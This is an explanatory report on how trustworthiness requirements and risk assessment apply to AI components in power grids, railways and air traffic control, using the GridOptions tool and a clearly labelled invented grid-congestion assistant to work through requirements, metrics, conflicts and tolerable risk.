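# Trustworthiness and risk assessment in the life cycle of AI for safety-critical systems

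## Safety-critical systems, AI components and the stages of their life

A safety-critical system is one whose failure could kill or injure people, or cut them off from an essential service. Standard examples are railway signalling and the equipment that disconnects a damaged power line. Engineers who build such systems have an established routine. They identify what could go wrong, estimate how likely and how severe each harm would be (this is risk assessment), set requirements that keep the danger tolerable, and gather evidence that the finished system meets them. They developed this routine for hardware and hand-written software. Infrastructure companies are now adding AI components, which are parts whose behaviour comes from a trained model. The companies need a way to show that these components are trustworthy, meaning that they meet stated expectations on properties such as safety, robustness,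 transparency and human oversight.

Critical infrastructure overlaps with safety-critical systems, but the two are defined differently. OpenMined's *Moving Fast Doesn't Have to Break Things* summarises the definition in the United States' Presidential Policy Directive 21 of 2013 as systems, networks and assets whose loss would seriously affect national security, economic stability, public health or safety. A payment network meets this definition, though a failed card payment injures nobody. A hospital infusion pump is safety-critical but is not infrastructure. Power grids, railways and air traffic control belong to both categories, but only some of their parts are safety-critical. A grid company's billing software, for example, can fail for a week without endangering anyone. It therefore makes more sense to ask whether a particular function is safety-critical than whether a whole network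 is.

### Advice and direct control

How much harm a wrong output can do depends heavily on whether it advises a person or directly controls equipment. Advice changes nothing physical until a person acts on it, whereas under direct control a person can at most step in. SESAR's *Automation roadmap*, from the European programme for modernising air traffic management, describes levels of automation. At level 2 the automation computes an optimal solution, and the human evaluates it, improves it where necessary and has the final say. Direct control begins at level 3, where the air traffic controller decides which aircraft the automation guides and can override it. At level 4 the system runs autonomously under human supervision.

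Most documented uses are advisory. DB InfraGO, which runs the German rail network, has introduced an assistant called ADA-PMB in four regions with dense traffic. According to Trackopedia's *DB InfraGO deploys AI-based scheduling assistant ADA-PMB*, it generates recommendations every minute for resolving conflicts between trains, and the dispatcher still makes the final decision and checks safety. Signalling equipment separately keeps two trains out of the same stretch of track, so a poor recommendation should mostly cause delays. Richta (2025), presenting the project for DB InfraGO, described a mix of AI methods with mathematical optimisation at its core, so it is hard to tell from the label "AI" how much of the behaviour is learned.

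A research project in German train depots comes closer to direct control. Siemens Mobility and Deutsche Bahn's *Konsortium entwickelt sichere Fernsteuerung mit KI-basierter Hinderniserkennung für den Betrieb im Bahndepot* (2025) announced trials of remotely controlled trains with AI-based obstacle detection, including one with a high-speed train at a depot in Cologne. An obstacle that the detector misses there could be a person. Chinese high-speed lines already use this kind of perception to raise alarms, with software that analyses video and radar to find people and objects on the track. 安's *人工智能+铁路应用场景，国家铁路局有新动作* (2026) reported from a government press conference that by April 2026 the railways had connected 56,000 cameras and dealt with nearly 310,000 valid alarms. These figures don't show how many intrusions the software missed, which a safety engineer would also want to know.

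At Maastricht, one of Europe's main air traffic control centres, the current aids only detect conflicts between aircraft, according to EUROCONTROL's *ARGOS Factsheet*. ARGOS, the planned successor, is meant to show conflict-free options as well.

Power grids have long used schemes that switch lines automatically after particular faults. Newer tools for choosing switching actions mostly make recommendations to human operators. Idaho National Laboratory's *Transmission Topology Optimization* describes a decision-support design that recommends switching options and sequences to control-room staff. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026), of the French grid company RTE, connected language-model agents to a power-flow simulator so that an engineer can request a study in ordinary words. In preliminary tests, an agent loaded a network,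 simulated the loss of components and retrieved the results. They list several problems to solve before operational use, including reliability over long tasks, and want explicit human validation of critical actions.

Sources differ on how fast AI is spreading through critical infrastructure. Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, a Carnegie Endowment paper of 3 December, argue that AI is becoming integral to the core functions of American infrastructure faster than anyone can safeguard it. They expect AI to displace human labour gradually, leaving fewer opportunities to intervene in real time or to reverse course. They compare this to the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet; the utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. Adoption in grid control rooms appears slower. NESO, which operates Britain's electricity system, found tools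 for optimising network layout partly developed and operational at 13 transmission companies in Europe, Asia and the United States, but judged that current products had not got beyond test environments or limited control-room support. It also reported that only a handful of companies had started to use machine learning for the purpose. For this kind of tool, the Carnegie warning is therefore more a forecast than a description of current use. Its argument about timing holds either way, since safeguards are cheaper to build in before a company depends on the tool.

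### The conventional safety life cycle

An AI component has to fit into the safety life cycle. Standards divide the cycle into stages differently, but the order hardly varies, and an automatic level crossing can illustrate it.

In the *concept* stage, the infrastructure operator defines the system's purpose and boundaries. Here, the barriers keep road users off one particular line, where trains run up to a given speed. *Hazard analysis* then examines how the system could cause harm. The obvious hazard is a train arriving while the barriers are open, and a less obvious one is a car trapped between closed barriers. Engineers derive testable safety *requirements* from these hazards. The barriers must be down a stated number of seconds before any train arrives, and they must be down after a power cut. *Design* turns the requirements into equipment and software, for example barriers that fall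 under their own weight.

*Verification* checks the result against the written requirements. *Validation* checks that the requirements and the finished crossing suit the real use. A crossing can pass verification but fail validation, for example if its barriers close so early that impatient drivers weave around them. *Approval* is the decision, usually by a public authority, that the evidence is good enough for service to begin. During *operation*, staff maintain the crossing and record its failures. When there is a *change*, engineers return to the earliest stage it affects. If faster trains are to use the line, for example, the old warning time is no longer valid, and engineers have to reopen the hazard analysis and everything that depends on it. *Retirement* needs its own analysis because drivers may keep trusting the crossing after its lights are permanently switched off.

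Each stage uses the output of the one before. If the analysis misses a hazard, nobody writes a requirement for it, and so nobody tests for it. The crossing can then pass every test with the hazard still in it.

Four parties divide the work. The developer builds the system and places it on the market. The infrastructure operator runs the grid, railway or airspace and uses the system there. The EU's AI Act calls these two parties "provider" and "deployer" and attaches legal duties to each. A grid company that writes its own software holds both roles. The controller is the person in the control room who acts on the system's output or overrides it. This person is called a "dispatcher" on railways and an "operator" in much of the power-grid literature, which can cause confusion with the infrastructure operator. The regulator is the public authority that sets conditions, approves systems and can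 withdraw its approval.

The more safety depends on a function, the more evidence that function needs. IEC 61508, the general international standard for electrical, electronic and programmable safety systems, defines four safety integrity levels for this purpose. For a function that has to act no more than once a year, level 1 allows an average probability of dangerous failure between one in ten and one in a hundred each time it has to act. Each further level is ten times stricter, so level 4 covers probabilities between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000. For functions that act more often or work continuously, the standard uses the rate of dangerous failures per hour. Engineers can estimate such rates for hardware that wears out. A software fault, however, causes the same failure every time the same conditions occur, so for software the standard prescribes more rigorous development methods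 as the level rises.

### Where a trained model strains the cycle

A trained model lacks a complete specification. Engineers can specify what the barriers at a level crossing must do for every state of the track sensors, but nobody can specify which patterns of pixels are a person on the track, so developers train a detector on examples. Verification compares a product with its requirements, so it is less effective when the requirements cover only part of the behaviour. The gap is narrower in power grids. No one can state a rule that gives the best switching action for every situation, but a power-flow calculation can show whether a proposed action would overload a line.

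The behaviour of an AI component also depends on its training data. A reviewer can find nothing wrong in the training code and still approve a model that fails in situations missing from its training examples. Such situations arise naturally in power grids. Viebahn, Kop and colleagues report in *GridOptions Tool* that cheap land in one part of the Netherlands has attracted a wave of applications for solar parks, and that control-room staff there now face unfamiliar flow patterns in which generation dominates. The training data for a model built on earlier years would have included few such days. The choice of training data is therefore a design decision and needs review as much as the code does.

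Finally, an AI component's behaviour can change after approval. Retraining can adjust all of a model's parameters at once, so a correction for windy days may alter the recommendations for calm ones, and test results for the old version do not automatically apply to the new one. An unchanged model's error rate may also rise when its surroundings change, for example when a new solar park starts up. The conventional life cycle may miss this, because its change stage starts when someone declares a change, and nobody has changed the software.

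Conventional software has milder versions of these problems. Large programs have gaps in their specifications, and a power-flow program given a bad forecast produces a bad answer. But an engineer can usually trace a hand-written program's wrong output to a particular instruction or input and predict what a correction will affect. Both tasks are much harder with a trained model.

### GridOptions, a tool in a real control room

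TenneT, the Dutch transmission company, first applied a decision-support tool called GridOptions in the country's solar-park region. The tool is meant to relieve congestion, which occurs when lines would have to carry more power than they safely can. Grid companies plan for the loss of any single component, a rule known as N-1, so they already treat a line as a problem if it would exceed its limit after such a loss. One cheap remedy is to change the network's topology, the way its parts connect. Inside a substation, lines attach to conductors called busbars, and opening the coupler between two busbars pushes power onto other routes. The usual alternative, paying power stations to change their output, costs far more.

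The first version covered nine controllable substations and worked in the evening on forecasts for the next day. Viebahn and colleagues list five quantities that it tries to keep low:

- line loading with the grid intact
- line loading after the loss of one component
- the number of times in the day at which switching takes place
- the number of open couplers
- the amount of switching between one topology and the next

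The DC load flow, a fast, simplified calculation, first screens the permitted topologies for every time step. The program then links topologies into plans for the whole day by searching for the shortest path through a graph, and repeats the search with many random weightings of the five objectives to produce plans with different trade-offs. A selection step reduces these to some 20 to 30 plans. The commercial simulator that TenneT uses daily then runs the fuller AC calculation on the selected plans.

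The controller sees a table that lists the highest line loading, the number of substations to switch and the number of open couplers for each plan and time step. Yellow and red mark loadings above the warning thresholds. Keeping all couplers closed is the default, and controllers prefer it when it works. Controllers choose the plan, partly because they may have information that the program lacked when it ran.

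The first deployment was more limited than the design. TenneT used a fixed shortlist of plans, to be revised perhaps once a month after discussion with controllers, because computing new plans every day took too long and controllers would have had to understand an unfamiliar set each time. Viebahn and colleagues, who developed the system, report early results in which simple plans often cut the loading of congested lines by 10 to 20%. They left the analysis of a large set of congested days to a later article.

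A newer TenneT study gives reason for caution about search methods in general. In *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026) computed every optimal trade-off for a highly congested day, within limits on switching and on open couplers, and compared them with the results of an evolutionary search. The search had missed plans that needed little switching and removed all the overloads visible in the DC calculation. The study did not test GridOptions, but a controller choosing from a list of plans cannot see which ones the search missed.

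*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025), a product of the European research project AI4REALNET, calls GridOptions the first AI-based decision-support tool deployed in a transmission company's control room. However, the first version consists of search and optimisation, with machine learning only as a possible way to speed it up later, so it contains no AI component in the strict sense of a part that runs on a trained model. Leyli-abadi and colleagues value the form of its advice, which gives evidence for and against several options, and they expect this to reduce both blind acceptance and blind rejection. (Viebahn is an author of both papers.) *Advancing Power Grid Decision-Making* (Koster, 2025), a master's thesis written at TenneT, identifies a limitation in that the assistance runs only from the tool to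 the controller.

### An invented example: the grid-congestion assistant

Suppose a trained model takes over the search. The following case and all its numbers are invented. A software company (the developer) sells a grid-congestion assistant to a transmission company (the infrastructure operator). The assistant makes 2,000 recommendations a year, or five to six a day, for relieving overloaded lines.

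When grid data show an overloaded line, the model proposes one switching action. A conventional power-flow program, which contains no trained model, then calculates the load each line would carry after the switching and blocks the proposal if another line would exceed its limit. The controller accepts or rejects any proposal that passes. Nothing switches without that acceptance, so the assistant only advises. Unlike GridOptions, it offers a single proposal to accept or reject, a format that Leyli-abadi and colleagues regard as more prone to misplaced reliance.

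An unsafe recommendation is one that would overload another line if the controller carried it out. An overloaded line heats up and sags. If protection equipment then disconnects it, its power shifts to neighbouring lines, which may overload in turn, and in the worst case the failures spread and cause a blackout. A recommendation still counts as unsafe if the check stops it. One that merely fails to relieve the original line is useless but not unsafe in this sense.

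The definition is also narrow. Groeneveld and colleagues caution that a plan without overloads in a DC calculation may still fail on voltage, dynamic stability or the settings of protection equipment, so an action that counts as safe here could still cause other problems. Another weakness is that the check uses the same forecasts and grid data as the assistant. If the forecast puts tomorrow's wind too low, the same error may lead the model to propose a harmful action and the power-flow program to pass it.

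## Trustworthiness and how it becomes a set of requirements

A transmission company that buys the congestion assistant could require in the contract that the assistant be trustworthy, but no test could show whether the developer had met that requirement. Someone first has to decide which properties "trustworthy" covers, and then turn each one into a condition that the assistant either passes or fails.

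### Three definitions

The shortest definition of trustworthiness, in a vocabulary that the standards bodies ISO and IEC published in 2022 (ISO/IEC TS 5723), is the ability to meet stakeholders' expectations in a verifiable way. For the congestion assistant, the stakeholders include the controllers, the grid company, the regulator and the customers who lose power if a line trips. The vocabulary lists characteristics such as accuracy, resilience and usability as examples, but which ones matter depends on the application. A developer therefore has to ask stakeholders what they expect before deriving a test from the definition.

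The European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI started from ethical principles and derived seven requirements from them. Its 2019 guidelines describe trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust throughout its life cycle. According to *A Framework for Responsible AI Systems* (2025), each of these properties is necessary but none is sufficient alone. In 2020 the group added the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI (ALTAI), which turns the seven requirements into questions. Tokas, Omerovic and Halvorsrud describe ALTAI as a voluntary self-assessment, mainly for developers and deployers. The AI Act's preamble refers to the guidelines and, according to *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026), encourages developers of high-risk systems to voluntarily adopt further requirements inspired by them.

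The third definition comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose AI Risk Management Framework of 2023 is also voluntary. It lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI and borrows several of their definitions from the ISO/IEC vocabulary. Although both lists have seven entries, they match only in part:

| EU expert group | Nearest NIST characteristic |
| --- | --- |
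| Human agency and oversight | none |
| Technical robustness and safety | valid and reliable; safe; secure and resilient |
| Privacy and data governance | privacy-enhanced |
| Transparency | accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | fair, with harmful bias managed |
| Societal and environmental well-being | none |
| Accountability | accountable and transparent |

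NIST divides the technical properties more finely, which helps engineers. In a control room, however, it matters more that NIST's seven characteristics don't include human oversight, because the controller's judgement is one of the main safeguards. NIST covers oversight among the framework's management tasks, which it has begun to adapt for critical infrastructure. A grid company that copied only the seven characteristics into its specification would have no heading under which to require that controllers can reject a proposal.

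The definitions are compatible. The ISO/IEC wording gives the general form of a definition, and the two lists suggest properties that could be included in it. Together they give engineers a definition they can use, under which a system is trustworthy only if evidence shows that it meets the stated expectations.

### Trust, reliability, safety and legal compliance

Trust is a person's attitude towards a system, whereas trustworthiness is a property of the system itself. An air traffic controller may trust a poor AI assistant because its first fifty proposals came on easy days, or ignore a good one for months after a single embarrassing error. *Trustworthy AI* (Procter, 2025) describes ongoing observations of how British controllers work with their present tools, alongside a project that is developing AI agents to manage aircraft. It argues that research on requirements for trustworthy AI typically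 overlooks how people cope with doubts about their tools in everyday work. If so, a developer who only tests the model will miss some requirements that can be found only by watching controllers at work.

Reliability, one of the properties that trustworthiness usually includes, is the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time under given conditions. Suppose an obstacle detector in a train depot has missed nothing in ten years, but the developer kept no test records and never wrote down which weather and lighting it could handle. The detector has been reliable, but it isn't trustworthy in the sense above because nobody can show what it will do on a foggy night.

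A system can be safe even if its AI component is untrustworthy, because another part of the system may provide the safety. If ADA-PMB, the German dispatching assistant, gave erratic and unexplained advice, it would be untrustworthy, but signalling would still keep the trains apart. Railways generally seem to rely on this separation of safety from AI. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), by staff of the train manufacturer Alstom, reports that, because of its strict standards, the industry currently applies AI only to functions that are not safety-critical.

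An AI system can comply with the law without being trustworthy. For example, a law may require a person to supervise the system without specifying how much time that person needs. A grid company could then comply by assigning a controller who has ten seconds to judge each proposal. Whether a system can be trustworthy without complying with the law depends on the definition of trustworthiness. If a developer has excellent evidence but has forgotten a compulsory registration, its product may well satisfy the ISO/IEC definition, but it fails the expert group's, which includes lawfulness.

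### The objection that machines cannot be trustworthy

When people call a colleague trustworthy, they usually mean that she performs well and cares about not letting them down. They would feel wronged if she let them down carelessly, but nobody feels wronged in this way by a power-flow program.

In *Can We Make Sense of the Notion of Trustworthy Technology?* (2010), the philosophers Philip Nickel, Maarten Franssen and Peter Kroes argued that "trustworthy" fits machines badly if trusting involves crediting the other party with motives, and adds little to "reliable" if trusting is only a calculated bet on performance. Mark Ryan directed a similar argument at the EU expert group in *In AI We Trust* (2020). He concluded that people can rely on AI but cannot trust it, because it has no emotions and cannot be held responsible. He also warned that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from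 the people who develop and use it.

Leyli-abadi and colleagues reply by dropping the comparison with trust between people. They treat the ethical side of trustworthy AI as compliance with specific requirements. They cite Ryan for this, although his paper argues against the label "trustworthy AI" itself. Their reply also departs from the guidelines whose list they use. Those guidelines assume that AI systems can themselves be objects of human trust, an assumption that *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* calls non-trivial.

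Defining trustworthiness as meeting a set of requirements works for engineering, but a developer who sets easy requirements can meet them all and call the product trustworthy. Someone other than the developer therefore has to judge whether the requirements are demanding enough.

The other drawback concerns situations missing from the requirements. A grid company expects a trustworthy human controller to act sensibly when something happens that the manual doesn't cover. Meeting a list of requirements doesn't justify that expectation. This is a serious problem particularly for trained models, whose specifications have gaps to begin with. It is a good reason to state the conditions under which the evidence holds and to treat everything outside them as unproven.

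Ryan's concern about responsibility also remains, because the word "trustworthy" on a product sheet can still give the impression that the machine is responsible for its advice. A contract can counter this by naming the organisation responsible for each requirement.

### From a principle to a threshold

Principles such as transparency are hard to specify because they don't belong to any one part of the product. *Towards a Framework for Operationalizing the Specification of Trustworthy AI Requirements* (2025) calls such properties emergent and context-dependent. Whether a controller understands a proposal depends on the model, but also on the screen, the controller's training and how busy the shift is.

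Even a technical definition may be unusable as a requirement. The Alstom paper, citing an ISO standard, defines robustness as maintaining performance "under any circumstances", which no finite set of tests could establish. The paper therefore treats robustness together with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system is to work, so that a test team can cover the full list of circumstances.

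*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023) is an assessment catalogue from the German research organisation Fraunhofer that offers one of the more complete procedures for getting from principles to evidence. It covers six dimensions: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. For each dimension, the user first asks how much protection the application needs. A risk analysis then produces objectives, and the user sets criteria for achieving them. The catalogue then groups measures by whether they concern the data, the AI component, the component's integration into the wider system, or its operation. The user assesses each risk area, summarises the results for the dimension, and finally assesses trustworthiness across all the dimensions. The catalogue leaves the specific criteria open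 because they depend heavily on the application; software that screens job applicants, for example, needs different criteria from software that inspects car bodies.

The congestion assistant can show what happens between the principle and the final number. All figures in this example are invented.

1. *Principle.* The company starts from transparency.
2. *Concern.* Its engineers ask what could go wrong without it. A controller might accept a proposal that makes sense only if tomorrow's wind forecast is right, without knowing that the forecast matters.
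3. *Requirement.* For every proposal, the controller must be able to name the main reason for it and the forecast or measurement on which it most depends.
4. *Metric.* In a simulator, 20 controllers each see 10 proposals and answer both questions. The metric is the share of the 200 cases in which both answers are right.
5. *Threshold.* The share must be at least 90%, or 180 cases.

The requirement is narrower than the principle because it leaves out transparency for the regulator or the public, which needs separate requirements. The metric is narrower still because it covers only what can be shown in a simulator. Setting the threshold is a different kind of step because the 90% can't be calculated. For a safety requirement, engineers can work backwards from a tolerable level of harm, but here the company has to decide how much misunderstanding it will accept. It should record who decided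 and why.

One principle normally leads to several requirements. *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition* (2026) describes six European use cases in which participants arrived at 12 principles and divided them into 37 components. Metrics for these components need to cover people as well as software. Britain's National Physical Laboratory (NPL) also wants quantifiable metrics for both the technical and the socio-technical principles of trustworthy AI. Such metrics are scarce. In *Towards the Assessment of Trustworthy AI*, Anisetti, Ardagna and colleagues find that current assessment methods offer either high-level guidelines or low-level techniques, and that ways to concretely verify trustworthiness are still lacking.

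### Using ALTAI during design

ALTAI's questions suit a system that already exists. One, for example, is whether the organisation has procedures to prevent users from relying too much on the AI. A team with only a sketch of its product can say little in response except that the work has not been done yet.

Fedorova, Stefani and colleagues (2025), in *Continuous Assessment Driven Requirements Elicitation For Trustworthy AI Systems*, see a weakness in most assessment frameworks, because an evaluation after development can come too late for issues that designers should have addressed early. They adapted ALTAI for an AI-assisted decision-making system for railway management that was still in its design phase. They used ALTAI's concerns to derive positive requirements, rather than to ask whether the team had dealt with them. Some of these requirements are functional and state what the system must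 do. Others are non-functional and state, for example, how quickly or dependably it must do it.

They also sorted the concerns into those within the current scope, those relevant at later stages and those not relevant. The list of requirements depends on the project's technology readiness level, which is measured on a nine-step scale from a basic idea to a system proven in operation. An early research team therefore doesn't have to answer questions about matters such as staff training for a product that may never be built.

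The method might apply to the invented congestion assistant as follows. The question about excessive reliance is relevant now because it affects the design of the screen. This question could become a requirement that the screen show the expected loading of every neighbouring line before the controller can accept a proposal. Training controllers to recognise poor proposals is relevant later, once there is a working version to train on. The question of whether users might mistake the AI for a human being is not relevant to a tool that displays switching actions.

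The "not relevant" group needs the most scrutiny. Privacy belongs among the relevant concerns even though line loadings are not personal data, because the assistant's log will show which controller accepted which proposal, and a manager could use it to rank staff. A postponed concern can also be forgotten if the design team disbands before the later stage begins. The sorting is therefore safe only if every postponed concern has an owner and a stage at which someone must reopen it, and every dismissed concern has a written reason.

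Sorting requires people to match a concrete problem with the right requirement. *Developing Competency in AI Ethics* (2026) found that participants in pilots of an ethics training programme struggled with this step. One problem may also fit several headings. For instance, concerns about automated reporting in healthcare may come under human oversight or under robustness and safety. The heading a design team picks matters less than whether someone is responsible for the resulting requirement.

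Another limitation, according to *E-LENS* (2025), is that ALTAI does not tailor its guidance to how developed an organisation's AI ethics practice is. A railway buying its first AI tool gets the same questions as a company with a dedicated assurance department. Other instruments address the organisation directly. *Bridging Ethical Principles and Algorithmic Methods* (2025) mentions a maturity model covering governance, risk management and operational effectiveness, developed by MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation.

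Infrastructure operators have also used ALTAI as a questionnaire. *Application of the ALTAI tool* presents their responses for specific uses in power grids, railways and air traffic management. Because these are self-assessments, they are a better guide to operators' concerns than to system performance. Leyli-abadi and colleagues consider ALTAI and the AI Act's provisions too general for critical systems without further specialisation. Their framework, like the railway study, turns ALTAI's questions into design requirements and adds metrics.

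According to *Dr. Anna Fedorova*, a staff page at the Zurich University of Applied Sciences (ZHAW), two instruments for putting trustworthy AI into practice are now in use, and operators in the power grid, railway and air traffic sectors have helped test them. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, reports that AI4REALNET has added new scenarios and performance indicators to its simulators for all three sectors. Developers can therefore measure some of the properties long before a controller depends on the product. So far, this work shows that ALTAI can yield usable requirements early. Determining whether systems built to those requirements are safer would take a comparison with systems built without them.

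### A certification scheme in numbers

An outside certifier needs a more uniform list of requirements than a single design team does. Forster, Schilling and colleagues developed one with CertX, a Swiss certification body, in *AI Assessment in Practice*. They analysed 38 documents, including ISO/IEC and IEEE standards, EU legislation and guidance from the European aviation safety agency, and derived a set of objectives, each with one or more means of compliance. A means of compliance may be a process the applicant must have, a document it must produce or a technical method it must apply. For example, one objective is to define metrics for performance and reliability. Its means of compliance include stating the expected performance on training, validation and test data and justifying the choice of metrics.

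| Property | Objectives | Means of compliance | Means per objective |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| General | 5 | 14 | 2.8 |
| Human oversight | 62 | 65 | 1.0 |
| Transparency | 29 | 53 | 1.8 |
| Reliability | 36 | 105 | 2.9 |
| Safety | 2 | 6 | 3.0 |
| Cybersecurity | 5 | 17 | 3.4 |

Human oversight accounts for 62 of the 139 objectives but has barely one means of compliance per objective, compared with almost three for reliability. Forster and colleagues began with reliability and transparency because technical methods for them were easier to automate, and they report a lack of established methods and metrics for oversight. An applicant may therefore end up showing only that an oversight procedure exists, which is weaker evidence than showing that it works.

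Two objectives for safety seem oddly few for a scheme meant to cover high-risk systems. The number is probably low because harm depends on the whole installation and sector standards already deal with it, so a general list for AI components has little to add, not because safety matters less than transparency. For a grid or a railway, the scheme could therefore supplement the conventional safety life cycle but not replace it. The scheme had no objectives yet for fairness or data privacy, and Forster and colleagues note that fairness has no universally accepted metrics.

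The counts also depend on how the team drafts its list. For reliability, an earlier version had 44 objectives and 156 means of compliance, and a later one had 36 and 105. For transparency, both versions had 29 objectives, but the means of compliance fell from 100 to 53. A product that satisfies more items is not necessarily more trustworthy, because the team can write the same content as one long item or three short ones.

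The team tested its workflow and methods on two image-recognition tasks, classifying skin lesions and detecting vehicles on construction sites. Neither task resembles advising a control room, and the team reports no certificate issued under the scheme. Stefan Brunner and Carmen Frischknecht-Gruber, who co-wrote an earlier paper on the certification project, now work on a project closer to infrastructure, ZHAW's *Verification and Validation Framework for Safe Railway AI Systems Across Their Lifecycle*. It began in November 2024 with Stadler Signalling and aims for an AI-based signalling system that an authority could certify.

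### When two requirements conflict

Requirements that are each reasonable may be impossible to meet together. The congestion assistant's transparency requirement, with its 90% threshold, has this problem. The figures below are again invented.

The developer tests two forms of explanation. The short one shows the overloaded line, the proposed switching and the loadings afterwards, and takes one minute to read. The full one adds the best alternative that the model rejected and the forecasts the proposal depends on, and takes four minutes. Controllers answer both questions correctly in 124 of the 200 simulator cases (62%) with the short version and in 184 (92%) with the full version, so only the full version passes.

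The company has another requirement, derived from human agency and oversight, that controllers must be able to assess every proposal before they have to act on it. Because overloads cluster, average reading time doesn't show whether this requirement is met. Reading 2,000 full explanations a year takes about 133 hours, or about 22 minutes a day, but on a windy afternoon six proposals may arrive within half an hour. Other work takes up 20 of those 30 minutes, which leaves 10 for reading. That is enough time for six short explanations, which take 6 minutes, but not for six full ones, which take 24.

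The company could also provide the full explanation for only some of the six proposals. If *k* proposals have it, reading takes 4*k* + (6 − *k*) = 6 + 3*k* minutes, so the 10-minute limit allows one, for a total of 9 minutes. The proposal with the least certain forecast is a better choice than the one that passed the power-flow check by the narrowest margin, because the controller may have information about it that neither program has. The margin is a less reliable guide because the check uses the model's forecasts, and a wrong forecast can make a dangerous proposal appear to have a wide margin.

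In the busiest half hours, average understanding then falls to (5 × 62% + 92%) / 6, or 67%, and it will be lower still if hurried controllers understand less than they did in the simulator. The company can keep the 90% threshold for ordinary periods and set a lower one for peaks, but it has to write the exception down. Otherwise an auditor will read "90%" and assume that it also holds during peaks, when understanding matters most.

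Better design can ease the conflict. Leyli-abadi and colleagues describe how users who work with many screens and applications must connect scattered information themselves before they decide. They propose hypervision, which brings the key information together in one interface. If this cut the controller's other work from 20 minutes to 16, there would be time for two full explanations instead of one. TenneT's fixed shortlist of plans for GridOptions was partly a response to the same pressure on controllers' time.

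Some properties cannot be captured by a threshold. Human agency includes the controllers' ability to run the grid on their own judgement, and Leyli-abadi and colleagues count the loss of skill among the risks that design requirements should reduce. The share of proposals that controllers reject is easy to measure but is a poor indicator of this ability. A rejection rate of 5% may reflect good judgement or inattention, depending on how many proposals deserved rejection. Scores in a yearly exercise without the assistant are more informative, though staff can prepare for an exercise. Skill also fades over years, and by the time the decline is visible, the colleagues who could have served as a comparison may have retired. The company can require every controller to work a certain number of shifts without the assistant and count those shifts, but experienced controllers and their instructors will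 have to judge whether they preserve enough skill.

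## Risk and the level that is tolerable

Someone has to decide how often an unsafe recommendation from the congestion assistant may lead to an overloaded line. Engineers need this tolerable level of harm to derive a threshold for the assistant. The developer and the grid company can only agree on a number if they mean the same thing by "risk".

### Two definitions of risk

Article 3 of the EU's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. ISO 31000, the general international standard for risk management, defines it as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. Leone de Castris, in *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, explains that the ISO definition takes the organisation's point of view and includes good surprises as well as bad ones. The AI Act's definition comes from product safety and covers damage to health, property and the environment,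 and interference with fundamental rights.

The same event can count as a risk under one definition but not the other. The possibility that the congestion assistant might save more money than planned is part of the risk under ISO 31000 but not under the AI Act. If an overload cuts off a village and the company owes no compensation, the harm counts under the AI Act, but under ISO 31000 it counts only if it affects one of the company's objectives, such as reliable supply. Most grid companies presumably have that objective, so the two definitions may give similar results in practice. The AI Act's definition is still better for a safety assessment, because most people harmed by a blackout are outside the company.

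Railway law defines risk similarly. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) combines the severity of harm with the frequency of the accidents and incidents that cause it. Frequency, unlike probability, depends on how much a system is used. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 probability of making an unsafe recommendation, a company that uses it twice as much doubles the frequency of unsafe recommendations, while the probability stays the same. The regulation also defines safety as freedom from *unacceptable* risk, so a safe system may still carry some risk.

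Multiplying likelihood by severity gives a convenient single figure, but very different risks can have the same figure. Suppose one fault cuts off 100,000 customers once a century and another cuts off 1,000 customers every year. Both average 1,000 customers a year, but only the first could overwhelm a region's emergency services. Safety rules therefore often set separate limits for different severities.

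### Hazard, exposure and vulnerability

A single figure for risk also gives little guidance on how to reduce it. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024), in *AI-Related Risk*, borrow a method from disaster research that splits risk into three components, all of which must be present for there to be any risk. *Hazard* is the source of potential harm, including its magnitude and often its probability. *Exposure* is who or what could be harmed, and *vulnerability* is how badly the hazard would affect them. For a volcano, the hazard is the eruption, the exposure is the people and buildings nearby, and the vulnerability comes from a lack of shelters or evacuation plans.

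This is not a third definition. Zanotti and colleagues state that they keep the usual understanding of risk as probability combined with magnitude, and decompose particular risks to make them easier to reduce. The method works as follows for the invented assistant:

| Component | In the example | A measure that reduces it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hazard | An unsafe recommendation that would overload a line | The power-flow check, which blocks most such proposals |
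| Exposure | The customers, repair crews and equipment that an overload could affect | Using the assistant at first only in a region with few customers |
| Vulnerability | How badly a power cut would affect those customers | Backup generators at hospitals and waterworks |

Different organisations control these measures. The developer can improve the model, but the grid company decides where to use it, and the hospital buys the generator. An assessment that covered only the model would therefore miss two of the three ways to reduce the risk.

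The components of risk are sometimes hard to separate. In the companion paper *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2024) treat AI safety components in electricity supply as high-risk because of the hazard, whatever the exposure and vulnerability. That seems incomplete for a power grid. The same overload is far more serious on a line that supplies a city than on one that supplies a few farms, because the exposure is greater.

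### How to decide what is tolerable

British law for safety-critical industries generally requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. *AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari et al., 2024) describes ALARP's three bands of risk. Intolerable risks are unjustifiable except in extraordinary circumstances, and broadly accepted risks need only good practice. Risks in the middle band are tolerable only if the company has taken every reasonably practicable measure against them. On the prevailing interpretation, the company must keep adding measures until the cost, time and effort of a further one would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk.

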